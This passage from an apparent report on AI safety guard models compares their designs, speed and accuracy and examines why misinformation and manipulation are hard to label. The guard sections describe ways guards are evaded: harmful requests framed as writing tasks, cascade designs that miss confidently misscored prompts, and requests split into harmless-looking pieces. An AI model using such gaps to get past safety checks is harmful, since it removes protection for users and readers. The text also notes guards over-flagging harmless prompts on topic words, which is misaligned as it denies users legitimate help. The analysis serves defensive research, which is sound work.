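This requires a label for every token, and most datasets have only one label per response. The Qwen team cut off each unsafe response after every token and had several language models continue each fragment. They marked a token as the start of unsafe content if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model classified the fragment itself as unsafe. The method assumes that a response becomes harmful at an identifiable point. Instructions for a weapon may have such a point, but a misleading article can consist of accurate sentences that together suggest something false.

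The streaming version is only slightly less accurate than the generative version on English text. At eight billion parameters, its average F1 was 0.883 on prompts and 0.811 on responses, against 0.900 and 0.839 for the generative version. (The averages use whichever mode scored better on each test set.) The Qwen team also tested both versions on its own Chinese prompts about politically sensitive subjects, the policy category that covers political falsehoods. This is the nearest available test to misinformation, and writing out the verdict brought no benefit on it. In strict mode, the streaming version scored 0.889 and the generative version 0.886.

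In about 86% of the 813 responses in a separate test, the first token that the streaming guard flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked. The team had first removed responses on which the annotators disagreed, which probably made the test easier.

### Guards that reason before answering

Some generative guards can write an analysis before the verdict. Nemotron 3.5 has two modes, which the operator selects with a control word in the input. In direct mode, the guard writes the verdict and, on request, the violated categories. In reasoning mode, it first writes a short explanation of how the policy applies, then predicts the verdict from text that includes this explanation. For prompt (c), the guard could note that the user mentions a class and look for a rule on educational use.

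A decoder writes one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through the model. Singh and colleagues timed Nemotron 3.5 in direct mode on text prompts with custom policies. The first token appeared after about 17 milliseconds and the full answer after 33. If we assume, for illustration, that each further token takes four milliseconds, writing a 150-token explanation first would delay the verdict by 0.6 seconds. An application that waits for its input guard would impose that delay on every user, though the great majority send harmless prompts. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend direct mode for fast screening and reasoning for audits and policy reviews.

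Reasoning did not make the guard more accurate overall. On two tests of custom policies, average F1 was 0.85 in both modes, but this average hides large differences:

| Policy or scenario | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 |

None of these policies specifically covered misinformation or persuasion, so reasoning could still help there, though nothing in the table suggests that it would.

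An auditor should also be careful with a guard's explanations. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard from the software company ServiceNow, says that its developers produced examples of reasoning for training by giving a language model the text with the correct label and asking it to explain the decision. Such examples teach a guard to write good justifications, but these may not reveal what determined the verdict. On a disputed request such as (d), a capable model could probably write a convincing explanation for either answer.

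*PSRT* proposes saving time by giving the guard a ready-made reasoning trace instead of having it write a new one for each prompt.

### Size and speed

Encoders are much smaller than most generative guards and do not generate text. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) timed their encoder, a different model from GLiGuard, against two generative guards, YuFeng-XGuard and WildGuard. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) compared an encoder called Ettin with Llama Guard 4. The table also includes results from Zaratiana and colleagues for GLiGuard and Qwen3Guard, and from Singh and colleagues for Nemotron 3.5. All the models were timed on one request at a time, but the inputs differed.

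| Guard | Design | Parameters | Milliseconds per request | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard | Encoder | 145 million | 19 | A100 |
| Ettin | Encoder | 150 million | 16 | V100 |
| GLiGuard | Encoder | 0.3 billion | 26–73 | A100 |
| Nemotron 3.5, direct mode | Generative | 4 billion | 33 | H100 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Generative | 8 billion | 51 | A100 |
| Qwen3Guard | Generative | 8 billion | 423–486 | A100 |
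| WildGuard | Generative | 7 billion | 744 | A100 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Generative | 12 billion | 917 | V100 |

Much of this difference comes from the test conditions. Singh and colleagues also timed Llama Guard 4, on a newer H100 GPU with software designed for fast serving, and it took 44 milliseconds instead of 917. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard responds up to 17 times as fast as Qwen3Guard, but they ran Qwen3Guard through a general-purpose software library. With better serving software, the gap would probably be smaller.

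The length of a classifier's answer can affect its speed more than the size of the model does. In tests by Zaratiana and colleagues, a ShieldGemma model with 27 billion parameters, which outputs only "Yes" or "No", took 85 milliseconds on short inputs. A Qwen3Guard model with four billion parameters, which outputs several lines, took 421 milliseconds.

A well-run generative guard in direct mode is nearly as fast as an encoder on a single prompt, so the stronger argument for encoders is that they cost less when every message must be checked. Lee and colleagues spent $0.022 to run HarmAug-Guard on WildGuard's test set, compared with $0.083 for Llama Guard 3 and $0.180 for WildGuard. Jeon and colleagues add that Ettin can run without a GPU, on an ordinary processor that costs $0.25 an hour.

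### How much accuracy a small encoder gives up

Small encoders score close to much larger guards on English prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 0.877 on five test sets, while PolyGuard, the best guard they tested, averaged 0.894 and Llama Guard 4 averaged 0.825. On a different group of tests that included responses, HarmAug-Guard averaged 0.736, its teacher 0.708, and WildGuard 0.748.

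Minko and colleagues found a wider gap across prompts and responses, where their best encoder averaged 0.769 and YuFeng-XGuard averaged 0.864. On multilingual responses, the scores were 0.589 and 0.792. An operator who screens English prompts loses little performance by choosing an encoder, but one who screens political posts in a dozen languages may lose a lot.

The evidence from Jeon and colleagues is harder to use because their encoders judged responses, while the test labels described the original prompts. The encoders beat Llama Guard 4, with F1 scores of 0.547 and 0.449 against 0.385, but a general language model with a suitable prompt reached 0.767. When the team kept only examples on which several automated judges agreed, the encoders' scores rose to 0.800 and 0.894. They conclude that noisy labels limit the results more than the architecture does. That may be right, but removing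 the disputed examples also removes many of the hardest ones.

All these figures concern harmful content in general. The best evidence on misleading persuasion comes from Zaratiana and colleagues, who read through GLiGuard's mistakes and found a handful of this kind. GLiGuard failed to flag a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and another for a blog post on why anorexia is a healthy lifestyle. Zaratiana and colleagues describe these as requests for persuasive misinformation in the form of ordinary writing tasks, which is also the form of prompt (b).

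Such errors weaken a popular compromise in which an encoder screens every prompt and passes uncertain cases to a larger guard. Minko and colleagues use this design, and Jeon and colleagues recommend something similar. It works when the encoder scores difficult prompts near the threshold. If the encoder gives the detergent advertisement a confidently low score, the larger guard never receives it.

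### Topic words, recent facts and wider campaigns

Training rewards a guard for using anything in the text that predicts the label. If "vaccines" and "autism" appear together mostly in harmful training prompts, a guard can reduce its loss by reacting to those words alone, and it will then flag the sincere question in prompt (a). GLiGuard, a small encoder, made this kind of mistake when it classified a statement that Donald Trump must be brought to justice as violence, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. *COGNIT-Guard* cites tests in which safety-trained generative models also overreacted to sensitive words in harmless prompts.

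Developers can pair training examples to make topic words less useful to a classifier, but only some pairs do this. The Qwen team paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that its guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger, but the word "bomb" alone still distinguishes the two prompts. For misinformation, a pair such as (a) and (b), built like the training pairs for HaloGuard 1.0, would be more useful.

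Meta's warning about categories that need up-to-date knowledge applies to all of these designs, because their weights stay fixed after training. Suppose a user asks for a post announcing that a candidate has withdrawn. The guard gives the request the same score on Monday, when the candidate is still running, and on Tuesday, after the candidate withdraws. Reasoning before the verdict does not help, because the model can reason only from its weights and the text it is given. An operator could add current facts to a generative guard's template, as with a custom policy, but someone would have to find, check and update those facts.

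Finally, a guard can judge only the text in its input. GLiGuard treats every prompt separately, and some of its apparent errors were fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled unsafe because of the surrounding conversation. A single message can also be too long for a small model. Prompt Guard 2, an encoder from Meta that detects jailbreaks and prompt injections, takes 512 tokens at a time. *AprielGuard* split longer texts into overlapping pieces and used the highest score. If a misinformation guard did this with a long version of prompt (c), the request could be in one piece and its educational purpose in another, and the highest score would probably come from the piece that lacked the purpose.

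Longer inputs help when all the evidence is in one conversation. AprielGuard's training examples run to 32,000 tokens, enough for many exchanges. Jeon and colleagues tested attacks that divide a harmful request into four harmless-looking questions and then ask the main model to combine the answers. Their smaller encoder received only the final exchange and missed 50.6% of the harmful cases, while a larger one with 400 million parameters missed 11.6%. The combined answer contained the harmful material, which made detection possible.

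Ten separate requests for the posts in (e) would never produce such an answer. The posts appear together only on the website where they are published, so the guard could not detect that they have the same author even if it were a larger model or took a longer input.

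## Why is misinformation hard to define for labelling?

A guard model learns from labelled prompts, so someone first has to decide which prompts request misinformation. Definitions of misinformation draw on four tests: whether the content is false, what the user knows or intends, how likely the content is to cause harm, and whether the user will pass it on. Annotators who relied on different tests would often label the same prompt differently.

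### Four tests applied to three prompts

The simplest test seems to be whether the prompt or the response contains a false claim. The question in (a) passes because it asserts nothing and an accurate answer would contain nothing false. The requests in (b) and (c) both fail, because the news article and the article for a media-literacy class would each say that vaccines cause autism.

A text can also mention a false claim without asserting it. *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation* (Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues, 2024) generated test posts by having a language model respond to a statement in the voices of invented people. One statement was that some conspiracy theorists think the CIA created AIDS. A post by a podcaster who ridiculed the theory was labelled factual, and a post by an activist who endorsed it was labelled misinformation. The labels depended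 on the writer's attitude to the claim, which is usually clear in a post. In a prompt like (b), the attitude is the article's, and the user may not share it.

An annotator who looked only at whether the user knows the claim is false would, oddly, flag the teacher's request in (c) and pass the one in (b). The user in (c) mentions a media-literacy class, which implies that they know the claim is false, whereas the user in (b) may sincerely believe it. Intent to deceive is a separate matter, and neither prompt contains direct evidence of it.

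The harm test gives the opposite result. A convincing news article could lead parents to refuse vaccines for their children, but a class that critically analyzes the same article is unlikely to have that effect. To apply this test, the annotator has to imagine who will read the text and what they will do next.

It is easier to guess whether the user will pass the text on, because people usually want news articles for other people to read, and the user in (c) names an audience. For these three prompts, this test gives the same result as the test for falsity. The two tests give different results for "Convince me that vaccines cause autism", which asks for false content that nobody else has to see, and for the fundraising email in (d), which has many readers but does not have to contain anything false.

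| Test | (a) Question | (b) News article | (c) Article for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is false | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user knows it is false | No sign | No sign | Probably |
| The user intends to deceive | No sign | No sign | No, if the explanation is true |
| The content is likely to cause harm | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| The user will pass it on | No sign | Probably | Yes |

Combining the tests doesn't remove the problem. A policy that required a prompt to meet all of them would cover none of the three, because none shows an intent to deceive. A policy that required a prompt to meet only one would cover both (b) and (c), and the teacher would get the same refusal as someone planning to publish the article.

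### What philosophers mean by disinformation

Philosophers and information scientists have tried to define misinformation and disinformation more exactly, but mostly for published information rather than requests. *Conceptualizing Disinformation* (Hayward, 2021) distinguishes the two by intent. On that view, an annotator could identify misinformation by checking facts, but would need to know something about the source to identify disinformation.

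*What Is Disinformation?* (Fallis, 2015) tested definitions of disinformation, including several by the philosophers Luciano Floridi, James Fetzer and Brian Skyrms, against cases that most people would classify easily. Each definition either included something harmless or excluded something deceptive. The last column of the table applies the definitions to prompts, which Fallis did not do.

| Definition of disinformation | Case that causes trouble | What an annotator could check in a prompt |
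|---|---|---|
| Floridi, 1996: the result of any defect in the process of informing | Includes honest mistakes, such as the headline "Dewey Defeats Truman" | Whether the content is false |
| Fetzer, 2004: a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead | Leaves out doctored photographs | Belief and intent, if the user reveals them |
| Floridi, 2005: false content whose source knows that it is false | Includes jokes and sarcasm | Falsity, and knowledge if the user reveals it |
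| Fallis, 2009: misleading content that the source intends or expects to be misleading | Includes satire that a few readers will believe | Whether the text would mislead its readers |
| Skyrms, 2010: misleading content that regularly benefits the sender at the receiver's expense | Leaves out kind lies, such as "You look great!" | Very little, because prompts rarely show who benefits |
| Floridi, 2011: false content that the source conveys in order to mislead | Leaves out accurate statements that mislead | Falsity, and intent if the user reveals it |
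| Fallis, 2015: misleading content that has the function of misleading | None of the test cases | Whether the text would mislead, and its function if the user describes it |

Under the 2015 definition, content has the function of misleading if its source designed it to mislead, as with an ordinary lie, or if the source regularly benefits when it misleads people. Fallis's example of the second case is a website that attracts readers with conspiracy theories. The user in (b) could therefore be spreading disinformation while believing every word, if they ran a site that gained readers from such articles, and no prompt classifier could detect whether they did.

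Fallis accepts that whether a text is disinformation depends on its history, just as a perfect copy of a Van Gogh is not a genuine Van Gogh. It also depends on the reader, since a forged letter that fools Dr Watson may not fool Sherlock Holmes. One of two identical articles can therefore be disinformation while the other is not, which makes the term a poor label for text that an annotator sees without its source or audience.

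The same content can mislead some readers and not others, so Fallis suggests asking whether it would mislead a reasonable person, a standard that US regulators use for deceptive advertising. This standard is probably the most useful part of the philosophical work for labelling, because an annotator can apply it to the text a user requests without knowing who the user is.

Misinformation is hard to define partly because accurate content can mislead. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked where the traitor Athanasius was, he truthfully answered, "Not far away." A modern equivalent might be a request for an article that describes ten children who were diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination and leaves out all research on whether vaccines cause autism. Every sentence in the article could be true, so a labeller who checked only for false statements would miss the request,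 but many reasonable readers would come away with the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

Prompts can reveal intent more directly than published text. Writers seldom state their plans in a published article, but a person giving instructions to an AI system may write "make it look as though the health ministry published this". Annotators can treat such wording as evidence of intent to deceive, but its absence isn't evidence of honesty, because a user who wants to deceive doesn't need to tell the system why they want the text.

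### Questions built on a false assumption

Prompt (a) asks openly whether a claim is true, but many sincere questions take the false claim for granted. "Do vaccines cause autism?", "Which vaccine causes autism?", "Explain how vaccines cause autism", and the request for a news article in (b) come gradually closer to asking for misinformation, and a labelling policy has to specify where among them such requests begin.

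The prompt "Which vaccine causes autism?" contains a false assumption, so an annotator who judges its wording could label it misinformation. Another annotator, who judges what the user is asking for, could reasonably label it safe, because the main model can answer that no vaccine does. Both would be following the falsity test, but their labels will differ unless the instructions specify whether to judge the wording of the prompt or the content of a good answer.

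"Explain how vaccines cause autism" is harder to label, because an AI system that followed the request exactly would produce a false explanation. But the user may be a parent who read the claim and wants to understand it. *Autism and Vaccines*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that about half of surveyed parents of autistic children believe vaccines played a part in their child's autism. If that is right, many people who phrase the question this way are not trying to spread misinformation.

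The harm test favours letting these prompts through, because blocking them would prevent the main model from correcting the false claim, as it would for (a). *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) cites research showing that debunking a false claim usually reduces belief in it. The greater risk is that the main model answers as if the assumption were true and explains a mechanism that doesn't exist. An output guard is better placed to catch that error.

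This reasoning applies less well as requests become more specific. Someone who asks for "the five strongest arguments that vaccines cause autism, without any counterarguments" may still be a worried parent, or a doctor preparing for a difficult conversation. But an answer that follows the request would leave out the correction that made the other questions safe to answer.

### Fiction, satire and teaching material

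Fiction and satire contain statements that their authors know are false, so a definition based on knowing falsehood would cover nearly all of them. Fallis excludes satire because its authors don't intend to mislead readers and don't regularly benefit when readers are misled. Iran's state news agency once reported as fact a poll that the satirical newspaper *The Onion* had invented, which Fallis treats as an accident. If the editors had then publicly insisted that the poll was real, the same text would have become disinformation.

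An annotator sees the request before any of this can happen. A request for a satirical story about a politician who sends his son into space is unlikely to fool many people. A request for "a satirical news story in which scientists confirm that vaccines cause autism" could produce almost the same article as (b), with the word "satirical" appearing only in the prompt. The reasonable-reader standard helps if the annotator applies it to the story the user would receive rather than to the user's description of it.

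Fallis counts even some teaching material as disinformation. Educators once created a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise, to teach people how to recognise false information online. They did not want anyone to leave with a false belief, but they did want the pages to be misleading, because an obvious fake would have taught visitors very little.

Prompt (c) could lead to the same situation if the teacher posts the article online with no warning, as the creators of the Minnesota website did. If the teacher instead prints it under the heading "Find the errors", the class has little reason to believe it. Nothing in the prompt shows which the teacher will do.

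Fallis also points out that disinformation can be justified, as when the Allies misled Germany about where they would land on D-Day. Whether a request fits a definition is therefore a separate question from whether a developer should refuse it. An annotator who can give only one label must answer both questions at once, and may mark (c) as safe because teaching is worthwhile, even though the article it requests would be false.

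### Claims that experts dispute

The tests so far depend on somebody knowing what is true. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook expanded the list of false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines that it removed. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020) gives the list in a later addition to the page. The list included the claims that COVID-19 was man-made and that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May 2021, Facebook stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made because investigations into its origin were continuing.

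Professional fact-checkers changed their position at about the same time. In September 2020, PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, published an article that relied on researchers who said nobody could have manipulated the virus. PolitiFact withdrew the article on 17 May 2021, explaining in a note quoted in Friedman's *Checking the Fact Checkers* that other experts now disputed that claim more widely.

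Both organisations had concluded that they could no longer call the claim of a man-made virus false, but neither had concluded that it was true. A policy with only the labels "true" and "false" cannot record that position. During those months, an annotator using Facebook's list would have given the same label to a post claiming that the virus was man-made and a post claiming that vaccines cause autism, although the evidence against the vaccine claim was much stronger. A policy could avoid this by recording the evidence for each entry and the date when someone last checked it.

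Misinformation is also hard to label when two different claims are easily confused. Facebook's rule referred to a virus that was "man-made or manufactured", but AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) describes the banned posts as saying that the virus came out of a laboratory. These claims differ because a natural virus could escape from a laboratory that was studying it. An annotator deciding whether a post broke the rule could confuse them as the news agency did.

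### Claims whose status changes after training

Facebook could change its written rule in a day, but a guard model's weights stay fixed after training. In June 2021, a model trained on labels from March would still have flagged claims that the virus was man-made.

Rules about misinformation can become outdated even when no scientific finding changes. In July 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, asked its Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, whether to relax its COVID-19 rules. Fortune (2022) reports that Meta had by then removed 25 million pieces of content. Meta argued that life was returning to normal in countries with high vaccination rates, though not everywhere. When the likely harm from a false claim changes in this way, the right label for it could change too, even though the claim is still as false as before.

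A policy might defer to an official body instead of judging the facts itself, but official bodies can change their positions. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. Scientific American reported that the old version cited decades of research showing that vaccines do not cause autism. In the new version the agency says that this statement is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies have not ruled out a link with the vaccines that infants receive.

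The research had not changed in a way that would explain this. Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) quotes the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics as saying that more than 40 high-quality studies of over 5.6 million people had found no link. The American College of Physicians' *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025) calls the idea of a link disproven. *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (Funk, 2026) reports that the CDC edited its page again in July 2026 but kept its position. A month later, CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls* reported that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still produced no evidence of a link.

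Suppose a developer had defined medical misinformation as anything that contradicts the CDC. The labels would have changed after November 2025, even though the definition had not. An output guard that followed this rule could then flag the accurate answer to (a). The claim in article (b) would have moved from "false" to "undecided", though it would still go further than the CDC, which has not said that vaccines cause autism.

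The CDC's page also shows why checking sentences one at a time is not enough. Some of its statements accurately report earlier reviews, such as a 2012 finding that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The page even acknowledges strong evidence of no association for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. But it misleads readers by treating gaps in the research as a reason to suspect a link for which there is no good evidence.

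In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges on 194 English prompts they had written, whose safety depended on slang or events from after July 2024. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar part to the model's input raised F1 by an average of 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm. The scores are for unsafe prompts in general.

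The benefit was mostly limited to information the models had not learned in training. When the added text or the safety definition contradicted what a model had learned, the model usually kept its verdict. An operator could therefore probably help a guard classify a new rumour by adding a note to the input. A note might fail for a claim that the guard had learned to treat as false, as with the man-made virus claim in May 2021.

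### How often fact-checkers agree

Professional fact-checkers are a useful comparison for annotators because they have time to research a claim and don't have to guess what a user intends. Allen and colleagues ran the most demanding test of their agreement. Facebook gave the team 207 news articles that its systems had selected as needing checking. Some were spreading widely, some concerned health or civic affairs, and some looked likely to be misleading. Three fact-checkers each researched every article and categorized it as, for example, "true", "misleading" or "false".

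All three fact-checkers chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and on the remaining 8.7% each chose a different one. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.38. The fact-checkers also scored each article's accuracy on a finer scale, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.62. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the others (0.69).

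Studies of fact-checks that organisations had already published found much higher agreement. In the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, organisations reached similar conclusions on 95% to 100% of 150 claims in political advertisements from 2008 and 2012, depending on which organisations were compared. In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) found 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. The two organisations gave identical ratings to 69.6% of them. After reading the other 228, the researchers concluded that only one was a real contradiction.

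Most of the other differences came from rating scales (98 cases), what each organisation chose to emphasise (59), or small differences in the claim itself (57). For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it "False", and PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. The two organisations appear to have agreed on the facts, but annotators would have to resolve such differences because a policy may treat a false claim and a partly accurate one differently.

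Agreement also depends on which claims fact-checkers choose to check. Only 10.95% of PolitiFact's articles and 28.65% of Snopes' rated a claim as true or mostly true. If each organisation had assigned its ratings at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed about two-thirds of the time on whether a claim was at least mostly true. Raw agreement of 70% or 75% would be only about 3 or 8 percentage points above that, though the proportions may have been different among the claims that both checked.

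*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post* on statements by President Trump. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false or misleading, but only moderately on how deceptive it was. The near-complete agreement calls for similar caution, because there was little room for disagreement about falsity. The *Post*'s database contained no statements that the newspaper had judged true, and the main comparison left out those that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true.

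Statements in the middle of the truth scale are the hardest to label. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared how PolitiFact and the *Post* rated statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The two agreed on obvious truths and obvious falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements. According to the Wikipedia article *Fact checking*, both had rated 77 of the same statements, of which 49 (64%) received the same rating and 22 received close ones. Agreement rises to 92% if close ratings count.

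Researchers often settle disagreements over labels by vote. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* had six professional fact-checkers rate news articles soon after publication and took the most common rating as the truth. This is sensible for new articles, on which no organisation has published a verdict. But if the dataset contains only the winning label, a classifier trained on it gets the same signal from a four-to-two vote as from a unanimous one.

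Ordinary readers can replace professionals to some extent. Allen and colleagues also recruited 1,128 Americans, who read only the headline and opening of each article they rated. When these readers knew the publisher, the average rating from eight of them, balanced by party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average. This was statistically indistinguishable from the correlation of 0.62 between individual professionals. With 22 readers, the correlation reached 0.66. The higher figure doesn't mean the readers were more expert, because averaging reduces individual errors and the 0.62 compares one professional with another.

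Larger crowds were still less accurate on articles that the professionals disagreed about. The team measured how often the crowd's ratings placed a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article that was not true. As the crowd grew, this figure levelled off at 90% to 92% for articles on which the professionals had been unanimous, and at 74% to 78% for the rest. Hiring more annotators corrects for carelessness and individual bias, but it helps much less when informed people disagree about what counts as misleading.

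### Should developers police misinformation at all?

The first reason for doing so is physical harm. Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed posts claiming that drinking bleach cures the virus, according to Rosen. Someone who believes that may die, and so may a child whose parents believe (b). After the CDC changed its page, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm told Scientific American that children would die as a result. Fallis describes a slower harm, in which false information weakens people's trust in one another and so makes accurate information less useful.

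Correcting falsehoods after publication is slow. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted 443 active fact-checking projects worldwide, and Meta had recently ended its programme in the United States. A language model can write an article like (b) in seconds, while a fact-checker may need hours to answer it. A developer who refuses the request prevents at least that copy from reaching anyone.

A free-expression objection to misinformation rules is that people are entitled to argue about what is true, and that the official view is sometimes wrong or premature. For 107 days, Facebook removed posts about a theory about the origin of COVID-19 that investigators had not ruled out. An AI developer's rule would reach further in one respect, because it could stop someone from drafting or exploring an argument in private, before deciding whether to publish it.

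Mistakes by a central authority also spread widely. In April 2020 Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or nearly 7,000 posts per article. One wrong article could have affected thousands of people, and one wrong label in a guard's policy could affect everyone who uses the AI system. Many people also distrust whoever makes these decisions. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans, and 70% of Republicans, said fact-checkers were biased.

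Defenders of such rules can reply that declining to write an article does not silence its author. The user in (b) can still write and publish it, and a developer may reasonably refuse to supply false medical claims on request. They can add that a developer who does nothing also makes mistakes, which harm readers instead of users. This reply works well for (b) but less well for questions and private exploration, where the user loses access to information and there are no readers to protect.

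The risk of error depends heavily on how broad the rule is. When Rosen first described Facebook's policy in April 2020, the company removed false claims that could lead to imminent physical harm, and put warnings on other claims that fact-checkers had rated false. Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made when it expanded the policy in February 2021. That claim had no obvious connection to physical harm, so under the earlier policy a post making it would normally have received at most a warning.

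A developer could write a similarly narrow rule, limited to requests for publishable text that states a well-refuted claim and could lead readers to injure themselves or others. Such a rule would cover (b) but not (a), the parent's questions and disputes about the origin of a virus. It would also miss many political falsehoods that injure nobody. A developer who wanted to stop them would have to accept more of the risk that Facebook took in 2021.

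## Why is persuasion hard to define for labelling?

A rule against false claims might not cover the fundraising email in (d) or the ten posts in (e), because every statement in them could be accurate. A developer who wants to restrict either one needs a rule about persuasion, but persuasion is ordinary and lawful. Job applications, charity appeals and advertisements all depend on it. Some people seek it out. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) mentions the demand for persuasive coaching in education and weight management.

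A classifier that flagged every request for persuasive text would block a large share of normal writing tasks. A usable category has to cover only wrongful persuasion, which most writers call manipulation, but philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins.

### Where philosophers draw the line

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, start from the common distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information. The philosophical accounts behind this distinction give different results for (d) and (e).

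One account focuses on deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief. That covers the posts in (e) if the user publishes them as real. The email in (d) would deceive nobody unless it contained something like an invented deadline. Deception is the easiest test to apply to a prompt, because the prompt can specify the misleading element, as (e) does by asking for ten different authors. But this test leaves a lot out. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone can exploit another person's emotions without causing any false belief.

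The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby classifies influence by how it affects the target's reasoning. She says it can bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter reason by triggering emotions and desires that go against their own judgement. An email that shamed a reader into donating their rent money would counter reason. The same email might not have that effect on a richer reader, so an annotator would have to imagine a typical recipient.

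This account fits (e) less well than one might expect. A reader who sees ten neighbours supporting a plan and concludes that it is popular locally is reasoning sensibly, but from fake evidence.

Annotators also can't assume that an emotional response is irrational. El-Sayed and colleagues cite work arguing that emotions have a proper role in good decisions. For example, someone whose street floods every winter has good reason to be afraid when an email describes a rival candidate's plan to cut flood defences.

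In a third account, Daniel Susser (one of the paper's co-authors) and two colleagues define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Prompt (d) mentions no audience and therefore no weakness to exploit. It would include both if it asked for an email to recently widowed pensioners suggesting that their late spouses would have wanted them to give.

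The condition that manipulation must be hidden is disputed. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that it has counterexamples, and a blatant guilt trip looks like one. Annotators who keep the condition cannot label the guilt trip as manipulation, but without it the category could include much ordinary advertising. The posts in (e) meet the condition because their readers would not know that one person was behind them, but it is less clear that trusting one's neighbours counts as a weakness.

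On Robert Noggle's account, manipulation puts the target into a "faulty mental state". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adopts this account in part. It plausibly covers both the false belief in (e) and a fear that is out of proportion to the danger, which would explain why an accurate flood warning is acceptable and a wildly exaggerated one is not. But to apply it, an annotator has to know how serious the flood risk is, which raises the same kind of factual disputes that make misinformation hard to label.

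On most of these accounts, (e) is a request for manipulation if the user plans to publish the posts as real. Prompt (d) is not a request for manipulation on any of them, because any manipulation would depend on how the main model writes the email. The model could list the candidate's policies or tell readers that they will have betrayed their children if they don't donate. An output guard is therefore better placed to judge (d), unless the user specifies the method, for example by adding "make them feel guilty".

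Real persuasion also mixes rational argument with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice". An annotator who can give only one label has to decide how much shaming outweighs the evidence. Noggle holds that even clear manipulation may be justified when other moral considerations outweigh the wrong. A frightening advertisement against drink-driving might be an example.

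### Labelling the method instead of the result

El-Sayed and colleagues found that AI companies' policies mostly addressed harmful outcomes, such as self-harm. Focusing on outcomes works for clear cases, but the outcome of persuasion often depends on the person. For example, advice to count calories may help one user reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues propose that developers look at the methods of persuasion, which they call mechanisms.

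On their view, manipulation also does harm through its process, because it interferes with a person's ability to decide, regardless of what the person then does. Rational persuasion doesn't do this kind of harm, though it can still end badly. For example, someone might follow good advice about nutritious food and unknowingly give a child a meal the child is allergic to.

Under one definition, an AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. And it is likely to damage the person's independence or the quality of their decision-making. The definition does not require intent, which helps annotators because they can seldom establish it. But to judge what is "likely", they must predict effects on readers they know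 nothing about.

The paper sorts methods of persuasion into six mechanisms and ranks them by the risk that the process itself does harm. The table gives invented examples of how each mechanism might appear in a political campaign.

| Mechanism | Risk | Example in a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | Posts under the names of invented voters |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | Telling supporters that their neighbours will look down on them if they don't give |
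| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | A campaign chatbot that claims to be losing sleep over the election |
| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | Praising every recipient as one of the most loyal supporters |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | Setting the donation form to $100 by default |
| Personalisation | Lower | Mentioning the school nearest to the reader's home |

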